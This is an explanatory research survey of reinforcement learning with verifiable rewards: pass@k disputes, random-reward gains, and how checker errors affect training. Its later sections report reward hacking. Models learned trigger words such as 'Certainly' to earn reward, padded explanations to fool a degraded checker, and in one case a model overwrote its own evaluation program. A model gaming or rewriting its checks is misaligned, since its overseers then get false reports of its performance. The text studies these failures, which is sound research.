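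Researchers compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by RLVR on about 17,000 mathematics problems, drawing up to 1,024 samples per question. On ordinary pass@k, which counts a question as solved if any of k attempts reaches the right answer, the base model caught up with the trained one and sometimes overtook it. The researchers then counted an attempt as successful only if its reasoning was also correct. A smaller language model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, judged each solution's reasoning three times. By this stricter measure, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts. The gap was larger for AIME 2025, whose problems appeared after the base model's training data ended.

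The results were weaker elsewhere. On two easier benchmarks, MATH-500 and AMC23, the untrained model could also solve most problems with sound reasoning, given enough attempts. Training did not improve results on Minerva, a physics-heavy benchmark. Another model, which had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1 before its RLVR training, showed no clear gain on AIME at large numbers of attempts, even by the stricter measure.

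Wen and colleagues also repeated the training and tracked how the reasoning changed. The share of correct answers with sound reasoning started rising within 20 steps. After 400 steps, the model answered most of the training questions correctly almost every time, but for the typical question, only about 70 percent of its correct answers had sound reasoning. The remaining flaws could persist because nearly all outputs on those questions now earned the same reward.

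All of these figures depend on a language model's judgment. Judging each solution three times reduces random errors but not mistakes the judge makes every time, and training may have taught the model to write solutions in which this judge finds no fault. Wen and colleagues checked some of the verdicts by hand. They also ran a test without the judge, training fresh copies of Qwen2.5-32B to imitate solutions from different stages of training. Copies trained on later solutions did better on AIME, and those trained on the final model's solutions nearly matched its first-attempt accuracy. The later solutions were therefore more useful to learn from, though this doesn't prove that each one was sound.

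Formal proofs avoid the problem because the reasoning is itself the certificate. In Lean, a proof that treated every rhombus as a square would fail at that step, even if its conclusion were true. The same applies to a program that comes with a proof of correctness. But Lean's kernel doesn't check any informal reasoning the model writes before the proof, so a response with errors there can still earn a reward if the final proof is valid.

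A Hamiltonian path or a satisfying assignment is correct no matter how the model found it. Long certificates are also hard to guess. Fifteen points have about 1.3 trillion possible orders, and in a network with few links only a tiny fraction of them are complete paths. So almost every accepted output must come from a method that works, at least on that instance. Short certificates are weaker evidence of a working method, since a model asked for a divisor of a large even number can answer 2 without any reasoning. Wen and colleagues consider programs hard to guess too, because the code has to run and produce the right results. They therefore used ordinary pass@k for programming. A 7-billion-parameter model trained by RLVR stayed ahead of its starting version on most releases of the programming benchmark, even with many attempts.

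## Why a solution that is easy to check can still be out of reach in training

A certificate that is hard to guess keeps training from rewarding lucky guesses, but the policy may never produce one. If a problem is in NP, its certificates can be checked quickly, but finding one may still be infeasible. For example, one division is enough to check a proposed factor of a 600-digit number that is the product of two 300-digit primes. A policy that can only guess has less than one chance in 10^290 of naming a factor, and it gets no credit for a near miss. In practice, RLVR would never reward this policy, even though the checker makes no mistakes.

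### One success in a thousand

If one in a thousand of a policy's outputs solves a problem, the chance that a group of eight contains at least one success is 1 − 0.999^8, or about 0.8 percent. In the other 99.2 percent of groups, every advantage is zero, so the group contributes no gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the weights. On average, the policy has to generate about 125 groups to get one that contributes a gradient for this problem. If one output in a million succeeds, it has to generate about 125,000 groups.

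Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) call these zero-advantage groups in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They point out that such groups are most likely to come from problems just beyond a model's reach, which are the problems it most needs to learn from.

The standard measure of what a policy can reach is pass@k. If each output solves a problem with probability p, and the k outputs are independent, then

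pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is one in a thousand, pass@8 is 0.8 percent, pass@256 is 23 percent and pass@1024 is 64 percent. If p is one in eight, pass@256 is within about 10^-15 of 1.

A benchmark score is the average of pass@k over all the problems, so the ranking of two models can reverse as k grows. For example, a benchmark might have two problems, where model A solves each in 10 percent of its attempts, while model B always solves one and never solves the other. With one attempt per problem, A scores 10 percent and B scores 50 percent. With 256 attempts, A scores almost 100 percent and B still scores 50 percent.

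### Does RLVR teach new solutions?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found the same kind of reversal in real models. They compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a physics-heavy benchmark, the base version of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model outscored the trained version by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. When the team trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition problems, pass@1 on the training set rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 fell.

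They concluded that RLVR makes solutions the base model can already produce more likely and adds no fundamentally new ones. To check whether the base models had only guessed the right answers, they read solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On the grade-school set GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They also found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, although they tested this on only two AIME problems. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written solutions outperformed its base model at every k.

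Wen and colleagues replied by counting a correct answer only when its reasoning was sound. By this measure, the RLVR-trained model was ahead on AIME at every k up to 1,024, though this did not hold on every benchmark. Others question whether a falling pass@k means that the model has learned nothing new.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 competition problems and tracked individual test problems. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number, so the total fell. The researchers attribute the losses to continued training on problems that the model can already solve. Once a problem yields even one success in eight attempts, its pass@256 is usually close to 1, so it can hardly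 improve, but further updates keep concentrating the policy on the solutions it already produces most often. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the two difficult benchmarks they tested.

That result is consistent with the arithmetic above, in which the model learns nothing from a group without a success, because they used a different reward. They gave failures −1 and did not subtract the group's average, so even a group of eight failures shifted probability from those eight outputs to others. Their full method, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), weights each problem by how much it could still add to pass@k.

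Cai and colleagues used a different method on five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, they found problems at the edge of a model's ability, had it imitate a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then ran ordinary GRPO. Averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points with this method and fell by 0.5 points with plain RLVR. The table gives some results from both studies, in percent.

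| Study and method | Model | Task | pass@1, before and after | pass@256, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Zheng and colleagues, GRPO | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2025 | 7.4, 10.8 | 53.3, 46.7 |
| Chen, Zheng and colleagues, BBG | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2025 | 7.4, 9.9 | 53.3, 63.3 |
| Cai and colleagues, plain RLVR | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH500 | 9.2, 12.4 | 73.6, 55.4 |
| Cai and colleagues, with teacher | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH500 | 9.2, 15.4 | 73.6, 88.0 |
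| Cai and colleagues, plain RLVR | Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | 0.0, 10.0 | 12.2, 36.7 |
| Cai and colleagues, with teacher | Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | 0.0, 3.3 | 12.2, 33.3 |

Plain RLVR's small average loss combines large gains and large losses. For Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, plain RLVR tripled pass@256 and did slightly better than the version with a teacher. But AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so BBG's 10-point gain amounts to three problems. On the three larger benchmarks, BBG's pass@256 was within half a point of the base model's.

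In 538 cases, one of Cai and colleagues' base models failed all 256 attempts at a problem, and 226 of these became solvable after the full training. Some would have been solved with more attempts alone, because a model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries has a 77 percent chance of failing 256 times in a row. The starting scores also look too low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a model trained specifically to reason, solved 15.2 percent of MATH500 at the first attempt, against 49.8 percent for the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Many of its failures may have been unfinished or badly formatted answers, which are easier to fix than missing knowledge. The new solutions may also have come from the teacher, so the experiment doesn't show which solutions can be found through reinforcement learning alone.

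*Ring-Zero* (2026) avoids that last problem because it reports on a trillion-parameter model that went straight to reinforcement learning. The model's pass@1024 rose early in training and then leveled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. On this evidence, both sides describe real effects that occur at different stages of the same run.

The dispute is partly about what "new" means. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a proof that methods of this family make no progress if the base model can't generate any correct answer. But a language model gives nearly every string some probability, however small, and Yue and colleagues concede that even random typing would produce a solution if k, the number of attempts, were astronomically large. "New" therefore has to mean "too rare to find in a feasible number of attempts".

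*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR can cross that line by improving simple steps, which then combine into long solutions. Suppose a solution has ten independent steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will get the whole solution right about once in a thousand attempts. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate of each step to 90 percent, the rate for the whole solution rises to 35 percent, even though the model has never been rewarded for a ten-step solution. It matters little to users whether this is a new ability or an old one that succeeds more often, since they can now get the answer.

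### Making rare successes more common

The ten-step example suggests starting with problems short enough for the model to solve. Zeng and colleagues automated this in RLVE. Each kind of problem starts at its lowest difficulty level. When the model correctly solves at least 90 percent of the problems at the current top level, the program adds the next level, and after a while it drops the easiest levels.

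To measure the effect of adaptive difficulty, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on sorting and multiplication with either adaptive difficulty or a fixed range of levels. With only levels 0 and 1, the model soon solved every problem, so all the outputs in each group passed and learning stopped. With levels 0 to 100, most problems were unsuitable for the model, and it learned more slowly. Adaptive difficulty did about as well as levels 0 to 20 or better, even though that range matched the test problems almost exactly, an advantage trainers don't normally have. In a larger comparison with 256 kinds of problems, adaptive difficulty consistently beat a fixed range of 0 to 20 for the four models tested, even though that range included every level the adaptive runs had reached.

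RLVE's advantage over continued training on a fixed dataset cannot be attributed to adaptive difficulty alone, because the two runs also used different problems. The same applies to a second comparison, in which training with RLVE beat equally long training on a large fixed set of mathematics problems by about 2 points.

Partial credit can provide a gradient on a single problem even when no output solves it. For a Hamiltonian path through five points, RLVE's formula gives about 0.24 to a list with three real links out of four and 0.03 to a list with two. If one output in a group of eight has three links and the others have two, GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives the better one an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it alone had found a complete path. But a nearly complete path may be a dead end that no small change can complete. For other problems, such as factoring a large number,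 a useful partial score is hard to define.

A trainer can also give the policy part of a solution. *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR* (2026) has the policy continue partial solutions written by another model, so it starts from points it would rarely reach alone. In the ten-step example, supplying five correct steps raises the success rate from one in a thousand to one in 32, and the chance of at least one success in a group of eight attempts from 0.8 to 22 percent. With planted problems, the generator already has a complete solution and could reveal as much of it as needed. The policy must eventually solve problems without the hint, so a trainer would have to shorten it over time.

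The remaining option is to search longer. If each output has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being correct, a group needs 693 outputs for an even chance of containing a correct one. Yue and colleagues increased the group size from 8 to 32, which improved pass@k slightly but still left the trained model behind its base model at large k. AlphaProof instead used its extra computation on a search that got feedback from Lean after every tactic, so it didn't have to guess a complete proof before learning anything.

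### Hard problems and hard instances

NP-completeness is a property of a whole problem, not of the particular instances a model is given. If P and NP differ, every polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT fails on some formulas, but this doesn't tell us which ones or how often they come up. Large random formulas with two clauses per variable are nearly always satisfiable, and simple methods solve them quickly. At about 4.3 clauses per variable, where roughly half are satisfiable, known algorithms are much slower.

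A model can solve nearly every 3-SAT formula in its training set and still be unable to solve the hard ones. It can also fail at problems in P, as when a 7-billion-parameter model makes mistakes sorting or multiplying long inputs. If P and NP differ, no trained model that runs in polynomial time and always writes its most likely next token can solve every instance of an NP-complete problem. But training on any real collection of problems will usually run into other limits before this worst-case one.

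The success of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is evidence neither for nor against P = NP. Proving the two classes equal takes a polynomial-time algorithm that works on every instance, however large. A benchmark has finitely many instances, and a lookup table could solve all of them. A deployed model also has a maximum output length, so it can't write down the certificate for instances beyond some size. A model's failures aren't evidence that P ≠ NP either, since another model or a conventional program may succeed where it fails.

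AI could still help settle the question by writing a proof. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changed what is known about 3-SAT in a way that no success rate on test formulas could have, because its proof covers every formula.

### Gains from random rewards

Everything so far assumes that the policy improves because the checker picks out its correct outputs. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested rewards that don't favor correct outputs. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and gave each output a reward of 1 or 0 at random, with equal probability. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 49.4 percent by 21.4 percentage points. Accuracy rose by 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers, and by 24.1 when they rewarded only answers that matched a chosen wrong answer.

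Other model families mostly did not respond this way. Random rewards had little effect on the Llama and OLMo models or made them worse, and OLMo2-7B improved significantly only with correct rewards. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the effect shrank on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model's training data. Correct rewards had a clear advantage on that test, while the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

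Some of the 21.4 points may come from the way researchers measured the starting score. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post to the study, reports that putting irrelevant text around the question raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points without any training. Chen, Zheng and colleagues measured a starting score of 64.5 percent when they accepted a correct answer in any box in the output. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a training method should at least beat what a model achieves with a few worked examples in its prompt before researchers claim that it improves reasoning. These corrections also reduce the gains from correct rewards. They don't explain why training with coin tosses would improve a model's habits. Researchers have proposed three explanations for that.

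Random rewards favor no output on average, but GRPO's limit on each update, called clipping, may. If ε is 0.2, a token with a probability of 50 percent can rise to 60 percent before the limit applies, while one at 1 percent can rise only to 1.2 percent. Shao and colleagues argue that this favors whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, often writes Python code as part of its reasoning, although it can't run the code. Before training, 65 percent of its answers contained code. Those answers were right 60.9 percent of the time, and the others 28 percent. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6 percent. When the researchers removed clipping, accuracy no longer improved consistently, and rose or fell by chance from run to run.

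If this is right, the gain doesn't come from checking, because the algorithm would strengthen a common bad habit just as readily. The NP account would then apply only to any further gain from correct rewards.

Qwen2.5 may have seen the test problems before. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the beginning of a MATH-500 problem, exactly reproduced the rest 54.6 percent of the time, compared with 3.8 percent for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore uses newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorized. On these problems, only accurate rewards brought steady improvement beyond the base model's limits. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with meaningless rewards switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

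A model that retrieves an answer does no search, so the gap between finding and checking can't explain its success. Of the explanations for the random-reward gains, retrieval damages the NP account least, because the gains would then come from a flaw in the benchmark. On problems whose answers the model can't retrieve, the checker's verdict would still matter as much as expected.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that the bias from clipping is too small to teach the model anything. They also found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, which counts against an explanation based only on Qwen's training data. In their account, a stronger model writes fewer wrong outputs that random rewards could reinforce by mistake, so random training harms it less and is more likely to help. But less harm would not by itself explain the gains, and Shao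 and colleagues had already objected to this type of explanation on the grounds that when most of the rewarded outputs are correct, most of the penalized ones are too.

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of a model's strength and the quality of its outputs separately. They used two checkpoints of OLMo-2, one from the end of its general training and one from slightly later, after training on more task-focused data had begun. In each comparison, both models learned from the same stored outputs with the same random rewards. With outputs from the earlier checkpoint, the earlier model gained 0.6 percentage points on average over 16 runs and the later one gained 4.5. With outputs from the later checkpoint, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7. The number of wrong outputs rewarded by chance therefore can't fully explain the difference in gains. Contamination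 is also an unlikely explanation because the test problems were synthetic.

The most striking figure, a rise from 13.5 to 80 percent, is the best of 16 runs. The rewards contained no information about which answers were correct, but picking the best run by its test score does use that information. This selection is a very coarse form of checking, applied once to a whole model instead of to each output. The average gains don't depend on it.

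On this third view, a large part of RLVR's success depends on what the model learned before the checker was used. This fits the arithmetic of rare successes, since even a correct reward is useless to a model that never succeeds. In the same experiments, the earliest checkpoints barely improved even with correct rewards. Two checkpoints both started at 3.5 percent and had an easy check available, but one reached 8.5 percent in its best run and the other reached 55 percent.

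Training with correct rewards and training with random ones changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B in different ways, so the 7.7-point difference between their gains (29.1 and 21.4) may not measure the checker's own contribution. With correct rewards, the model used code more at first, then less as it got better at reasoning in words. This did not happen with random rewards. Shao and colleagues warn in their revised abstract that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect real improvements in capability.

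MATH-500 is also a weak test of the certificate explanation because its problems have answer keys rather than certificates. A stronger test would compare correct and random rewards on newly generated Hamiltonian-path problems. No model could have memorized these problems, and a habit such as writing code would be easier to distinguish from finding a path.

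## What happens when the checker makes mistakes

A correct checker for Hamiltonian paths never rewards a wrong answer, and a coin toss rewards right and wrong answers equally often. Most checkers in RLVR lie somewhere between, so falling short of a true certificate is a matter of degree. Two rates measure it. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the checker accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of right outputs that it rejects. Together they give

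J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

J, which statisticians call Youden's index, is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for a coin toss and −1 for a checker that is always wrong.

### Why random errors weaken the signal

An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the output is right. Suppose a checker randomly accepts 10 percent of wrong outputs and rejects 20 percent of right ones. A right output then gets an average reward of 0.8, and a wrong one gets 0.1. The difference, J, is 0.7. With a perfect checker, it would be 1.

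GRPO responds only to such differences, because it subtracts the group's mean reward. In the earlier example, two of eight outputs were right, and after the subtraction they had 0.75 and the others −0.25. With the faulty checker, the mean reward is 0.275 on average, which leaves 0.525 and −0.175. Both are 70 percent of their former size. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, give the general rule:

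average reward = J × true reward + false-positive rate

The true reward is 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one. Subtracting the mean removes the last term, since it is the same for every output. Dividing by the standard deviation then rescales the result without changing its sign.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this means for a whole training run. Let p be the share of a model's outputs on one problem that are wrong. In the simplest version of their theory, p changes at the rate

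−η × (J / σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as the model is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction. If J is above 0, wrong outputs die out, however small J is. If J is 0, the policy drifts without any tendency to improve. If J is below 0, wrong outputs take over. Above 0, noise affects only the speed. At J = 0.5, for example, training needs roughly twice as many steps.

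That conclusion changes if training includes a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. The policy then settles where the penalty balances the reward signal. A smaller J moves that point closer to the starting model, so random errors lower the final accuracy too.

Rad and colleagues tested the theory without a penalty. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipped the test suites' verdicts. They did five runs of 1,410 steps for each setting. Before training, the model solved 12.8 percent of 594 other problems on the first attempt. The table shows its score after training, in percent.

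| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 10 | 18.6 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 70 | 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 70 | 0 | 14.6 |
| 0.0 | 50 | 50 | 13.4 |
| −0.1 | 60 | 50 | 0.2 |

The change was in the predicted direction, and even a slightly negative J destroyed nearly all of the model's ability. The experiment doesn't show that the noisy runs would have caught up with the clean one, because training stopped after two passes through the data.

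At J = 0.3, false negatives alone did less harm than false positives alone. Rad and colleagues relate this to the theory's predictions for late in training, but those predictions favor the run with false positives, which scored lower. The value of σ early in training explains the result better. When a model is right 13 percent of the time and the checker rejects most of its right answers, nearly all rewards are 0, so σ is only about 0.19, and dividing by it enlarges the signal. With false positives alone, σ is about 0.44. The formula therefore predicts that learning starts more than twice as fast with false negatives. Once the model is mostly right, the formula predicts faster learning with false positives.

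Other experiments are compatible with this account. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 48.4 percent on six benchmarks after clean training, 47.8 with 10 percent false negatives and 46.8 with 10 percent false positives. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) cite a study of grade-school mathematics in which false negatives did more damage than false positives, as the formula predicts for problems a model mostly solves. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) states that its comparison doesn't establish that false positives are intrinsically more harmful.

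### How many rewarded outputs are right

Even with a high J, most of the rewarded outputs can be wrong if the problem is hard. Suppose that 10 of a model's 1,000 outputs are right, and that the checker accepts 80 percent of right outputs and 10 percent of wrong ones. It accepts 8 right outputs and 99 wrong ones, so only about 7.5 percent of the rewarded outputs are right. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.8 percent for half of them to be right. If 500 of the 1,000 outputs were right, the original checker would do much better, and about 89 percent of the rewarded outputs would be right. With a sound checker, all of the rewarded outputs are right in both cases, even if it rejects most of the right outputs.

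If the errors are random, training still moves in the right direction. Each of the 99 wrong outputs had a one-in-ten chance of a reward, and over many samples no kind of wrong output earns more than any other. But suppose that all 99 use the same trick and that the trick always works. The error rates are the same, so J is still 0.7. Now the trick earns 1 every time, a right output earns 0.8 on average, and the remaining wrong outputs earn nothing. Training therefore favors the trick over the right answer. As the trick spreads to nearly every wrong output, the false-positive rate approaches 1 and J falls toward −0.2.

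This is an exploitable error, a false positive that the policy can learn to produce. The value of J before training does not show whether such an error exists.

### One word that ruins a model

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compares random and exploitable checker errors on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can always compute the right answer. The researchers trained two models for 500 steps per run, with a different checker fault in each run, and then measured accuracy with an exact checker. The table gives pass@1 in percent. Before training, the models scored 20.6 and 16.2 with the same sampling settings.

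| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of the wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of the right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10 percent of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any output that contains "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
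| Accepts any output that contains "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

With the "Certainly" fault, the models learned to begin their replies with that word but otherwise calculated much as before. Soon nearly every output earned a reward, so the advantages vanished and accuracy stopped rising. The "python" fault also rewarded a bad way of doing arithmetic, because the models started writing Python-like code, which they couldn't run, and inventing its result.

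Egashira and colleagues measured this connection as a trigger's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that outputs containing the trigger would have under an exact checker. They then trained OLMo3-7B with dozens of different three-word triggers. "Reason step by" and "let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage, slightly below zero, but before training the first appeared in 12.8 percent of outputs and the second in 5.9 percent. Rewarding "reason step by" produced a model that repeated its instructions and got 2 percent of the sums right. "Let me verify" became rarer during training, and the model reached 89 percent accuracy. With "to the result", a phrase that tended to accompany right answers, accuracy levelled off at 68 percent.

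Reducing false positives can even lower the trained model's accuracy. A checker that allowed near misses only above the right answer, or only below it, accepted strictly fewer wrong answers than one that allowed both. Yet models trained with the one-sided checker ended up less accurate, especially OLMo3-7B, probably because the reward pushed them toward consistent overestimates or underestimates.

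A model can exploit a checker's error only if it can find it. One instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the undeserved reward for writing it had no effect on that model. Exploitation also depends on how consistently the checker makes the error. When "python" earned the reward only half of the time, the models no longer exploited the error, and training was only slightly slower than with an exact checker.

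Policies also learn to get around false negatives, usually with much less harm. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer in English. Qwen3-1.7B-Base switched to Chinese, and OLMo3-7B inserted repeated words that confused the language detector. Both then learned the arithmetic, though after a longer delay. But if the checker rejects every correct answer on a subject, the policy can't avoid this by changing its style, and it learns nothing about that subject.

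### Training beside an exact checker

Arunkumar and colleagues studied faults closer to those people accidentally build into checkers. Their models explained the decisions of access rules, which determine, for example, whether an AI agent may use a tool. Each decision depended on some of ten features, such as the user's role and the target of the request. The features had only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program could compute exactly which ones determined a decision. The exact reward was highest for an explanation that cited all the features responsible and no others.

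The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps per run, with rewards from either an exact checker or one of seven kinds of degraded checker. In every run, they also recorded the exact checker's score for each output. On 96 new cases, the model's true score was 0.731 before this training and averaged 0.871 after two runs with the exact checker's rewards.

One degraded checker tested only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. It did not penalize extra features, so the model padded its explanations with them. In one run, the number of features cited rose from 6.0 to 7.5. The degraded checker's score on new cases reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667, so a trainer who saw only the degraded checker's score would have considered the run a success.

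Another checker tested only whether the model named the right decision. The model could already do that, so 137 of the 150 training steps gave no signal, and the true score ended at 0.714. A checker that used outdated rules did almost no harm, with true scores of 0.875 and 0.840 in two runs. It scored many outputs wrongly but usually still ranked the better explanation higher, and GRPO mainly uses the ranking.

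Random noise lowered the true score here. When the checker misread each feature with a probability of 15 percent, the true score ended at 0.678 and 0.648 in two runs. An explanation involves ten features, so about 80 percent of the outputs had at least one error in their evaluation. The result therefore doesn't contradict the tolerance found elsewhere.

Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues ran each checker on prepared pairs of explanations and counted how often it preferred the worse one. They also recorded whether it scored explanations too high or too low on average. Together with a short trial run, these measurements predicted which type of failure would occur, but the size of the damage was harder to predict. In ten runs with other models and software, padding always increased and the true score always ended lower than with the exact reward. The gap was only 0.017 to 0.096, compared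 with about 0.22 in the original experiment.

### Leaky tests that did little harm

The researchers in both of these studies chose the faults themselves. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied the faults of an existing test suite, and wrote down the main comparison and the criterion for harm in advance. Some models trained on 250 tasks from MBPP with the benchmark's original tests, about three per task. Others trained on the same tasks with about 105 automatically generated tests per task.

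After 400 steps, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct's training reward was 8.37 percentage points higher with the original tests than with stricter ones. Zhang scored both versions of the model on new tasks, using the stricter kind of test. The version trained on the original tests scored 0.20 points lower, with a statistical upper limit of 0.75 points on the loss. Results for two other small models were on the same side of the harm criterion.

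Some of the extra reward went to incorrect programs, since about half of the accepted programs that failed the stricter tests were actually wrong. But the share of false positives among the rewarded programs did not grow over the run, and the models had already written the same kinds of wrong programs before training.

The loss was small partly because there was little progress for a leak to undo. With either set of tests, training improved the model's results on new MBPP tasks by less than 3 points. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and Zhang doesn't extend the conclusion to larger ones.

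### When an error becomes dangerous

The word "Certainly" and the padded explanations worked on every problem, so each reward made the same behavior more likely on the next one. But a gap in the tests for one MBPP task lets through wrong programs for that task only. Even there, Zhang found no single trick for training to reinforce. On the task with the largest persistent leak, the 55 programs confirmed as wrong were all different. Right and wrong programs that passed also earned the same reward, so when a group contained both, the reward did not favor the wrong ones.

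A larger model might still find a shortcut that works across tasks, and the most general one is to change the checker. Gupta and Joshi's October 2026 survey of 58 studies on checker errors describes an experiment in which the model being trained could overwrite the program that evaluated it. One model, Phi-4-mini, ended up overwriting the program in 99.9 percent of its outputs and solved 1.2 percent of the problems.

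Gupta and Joshi conclude from the 58 studies that the structure of an error matters more than its frequency. Errors that a policy can learn to trigger lead to plateaus or collapse, while random errors mostly slow learning. Systematic errors that the policy can't trigger, such as those in Zhang's study, have limited effects or gradually reduce accuracy.

The type of error explains an apparent conflict between studies reporting that imperfect checkers are good enough and one reporting that noisy data is destructive. The first studies flipped verdicts at random. In one of them, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0 percent on MATH-500 when 40 percent of the questions had reversed rewards, compared with 75.9 percent without errors. The other study replaced correct reference answers with the model's own mistakes. This lowered the score by 1.5 points when 10 percent of the answers were replaced and by 9.8 points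 when all of them were.

J doesn't fully predict the effect of random errors either. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30 percent of the questions had reversed rewards, even though J was still 0.4. The evidence also comes from a narrow range of models, since 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy used a Qwen model. Nobody has yet developed a theory like Rad and colleagues' for exploitable errors.

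### Right answers that checkers reject

Programs that compare an answer with a key mostly err by rejecting right answers. Gupta and Joshi report that in mathematics, at least 99 percent of the answers these programs accept are right, but on average the programs accept only 86 to 93 percent of right answers. On general science questions, where answers often contain words, they accept only 35 to 58 percent of right answers. Test suites mostly err by accepting incorrect code, so learning only from failures, as in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, is better suited to them than to strict answer checkers.

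Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote almost 5,000 stored answers without changing their meaning and gave them to four checkers. The checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of them. For one widely used checker, spaces and punctuation caused 93 percent of the failures, and it could reject a right answer just because a period followed it. Models don't write all of these variants equally often, so the figures don't show how many right answers checkers reject during training.

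Xin also found false positives in a checker that allowed a relative error of 0.01 percent. The checker rejected every answer that was off by one if the right answer was below 10,000, and accepted every such answer if the right answer was 10,000 or more.

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 226,000 model-written answers that a standard checker had rejected. Two language models judged 38.5 percent of them correct, and a manual review of 200 of those judgments found only one mistake. The most common cause of the wrong rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the answer key, followed by formatting and by differences in notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality. The false-negative rate, which is the share of correct answers that the checker rejected, was probably much lower than 38.5 percent, because the model had written about four answers to each of some 250,000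 problems and the checker seems to have accepted most of those answers.

False negatives hurt training most on hard problems, where right outputs are rare. If only one of eight outputs is right and the checker rejects it, the group gives no training signal. Early in training, Xu and colleagues' checker found no right output for 50 percent of the problems, while the language models checking the outputs found none for only 35 percent. The policy therefore learned nothing from about 15 percent of the problems, even though it had solved them.

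### Repairing the reward

Xu and colleagues added a second checker, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that examines only the answers the first one rejects. According to Gupta and Joshi, this raised benchmark scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and lengthened each training step by about 6 percent. The second checker can't correct the first one's false positives, and it can add its own, at a rate that Xu and colleagues didn't report. The benefit depends on the task. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), a strong model-based checker mattered most for training on answers that are hard to compare, and less for competition problems with numerical answers.

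If the error rates are known, a trainer can correct the learning signal instead. One of two methods from Cai and colleagues replaces each reward with

(reward − false-positive rate) / J

With the rates from the first example, an accepted output gets (1 − 0.1) / 0.7, or about 1.29, and a rejected one gets about −0.14. Right outputs then average exactly 1 and wrong ones exactly 0, as they would with a perfect checker. But when J is small, dividing by it greatly increases the random variation. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which would cancel the correction, so the corrected values must replace its usual advantages.

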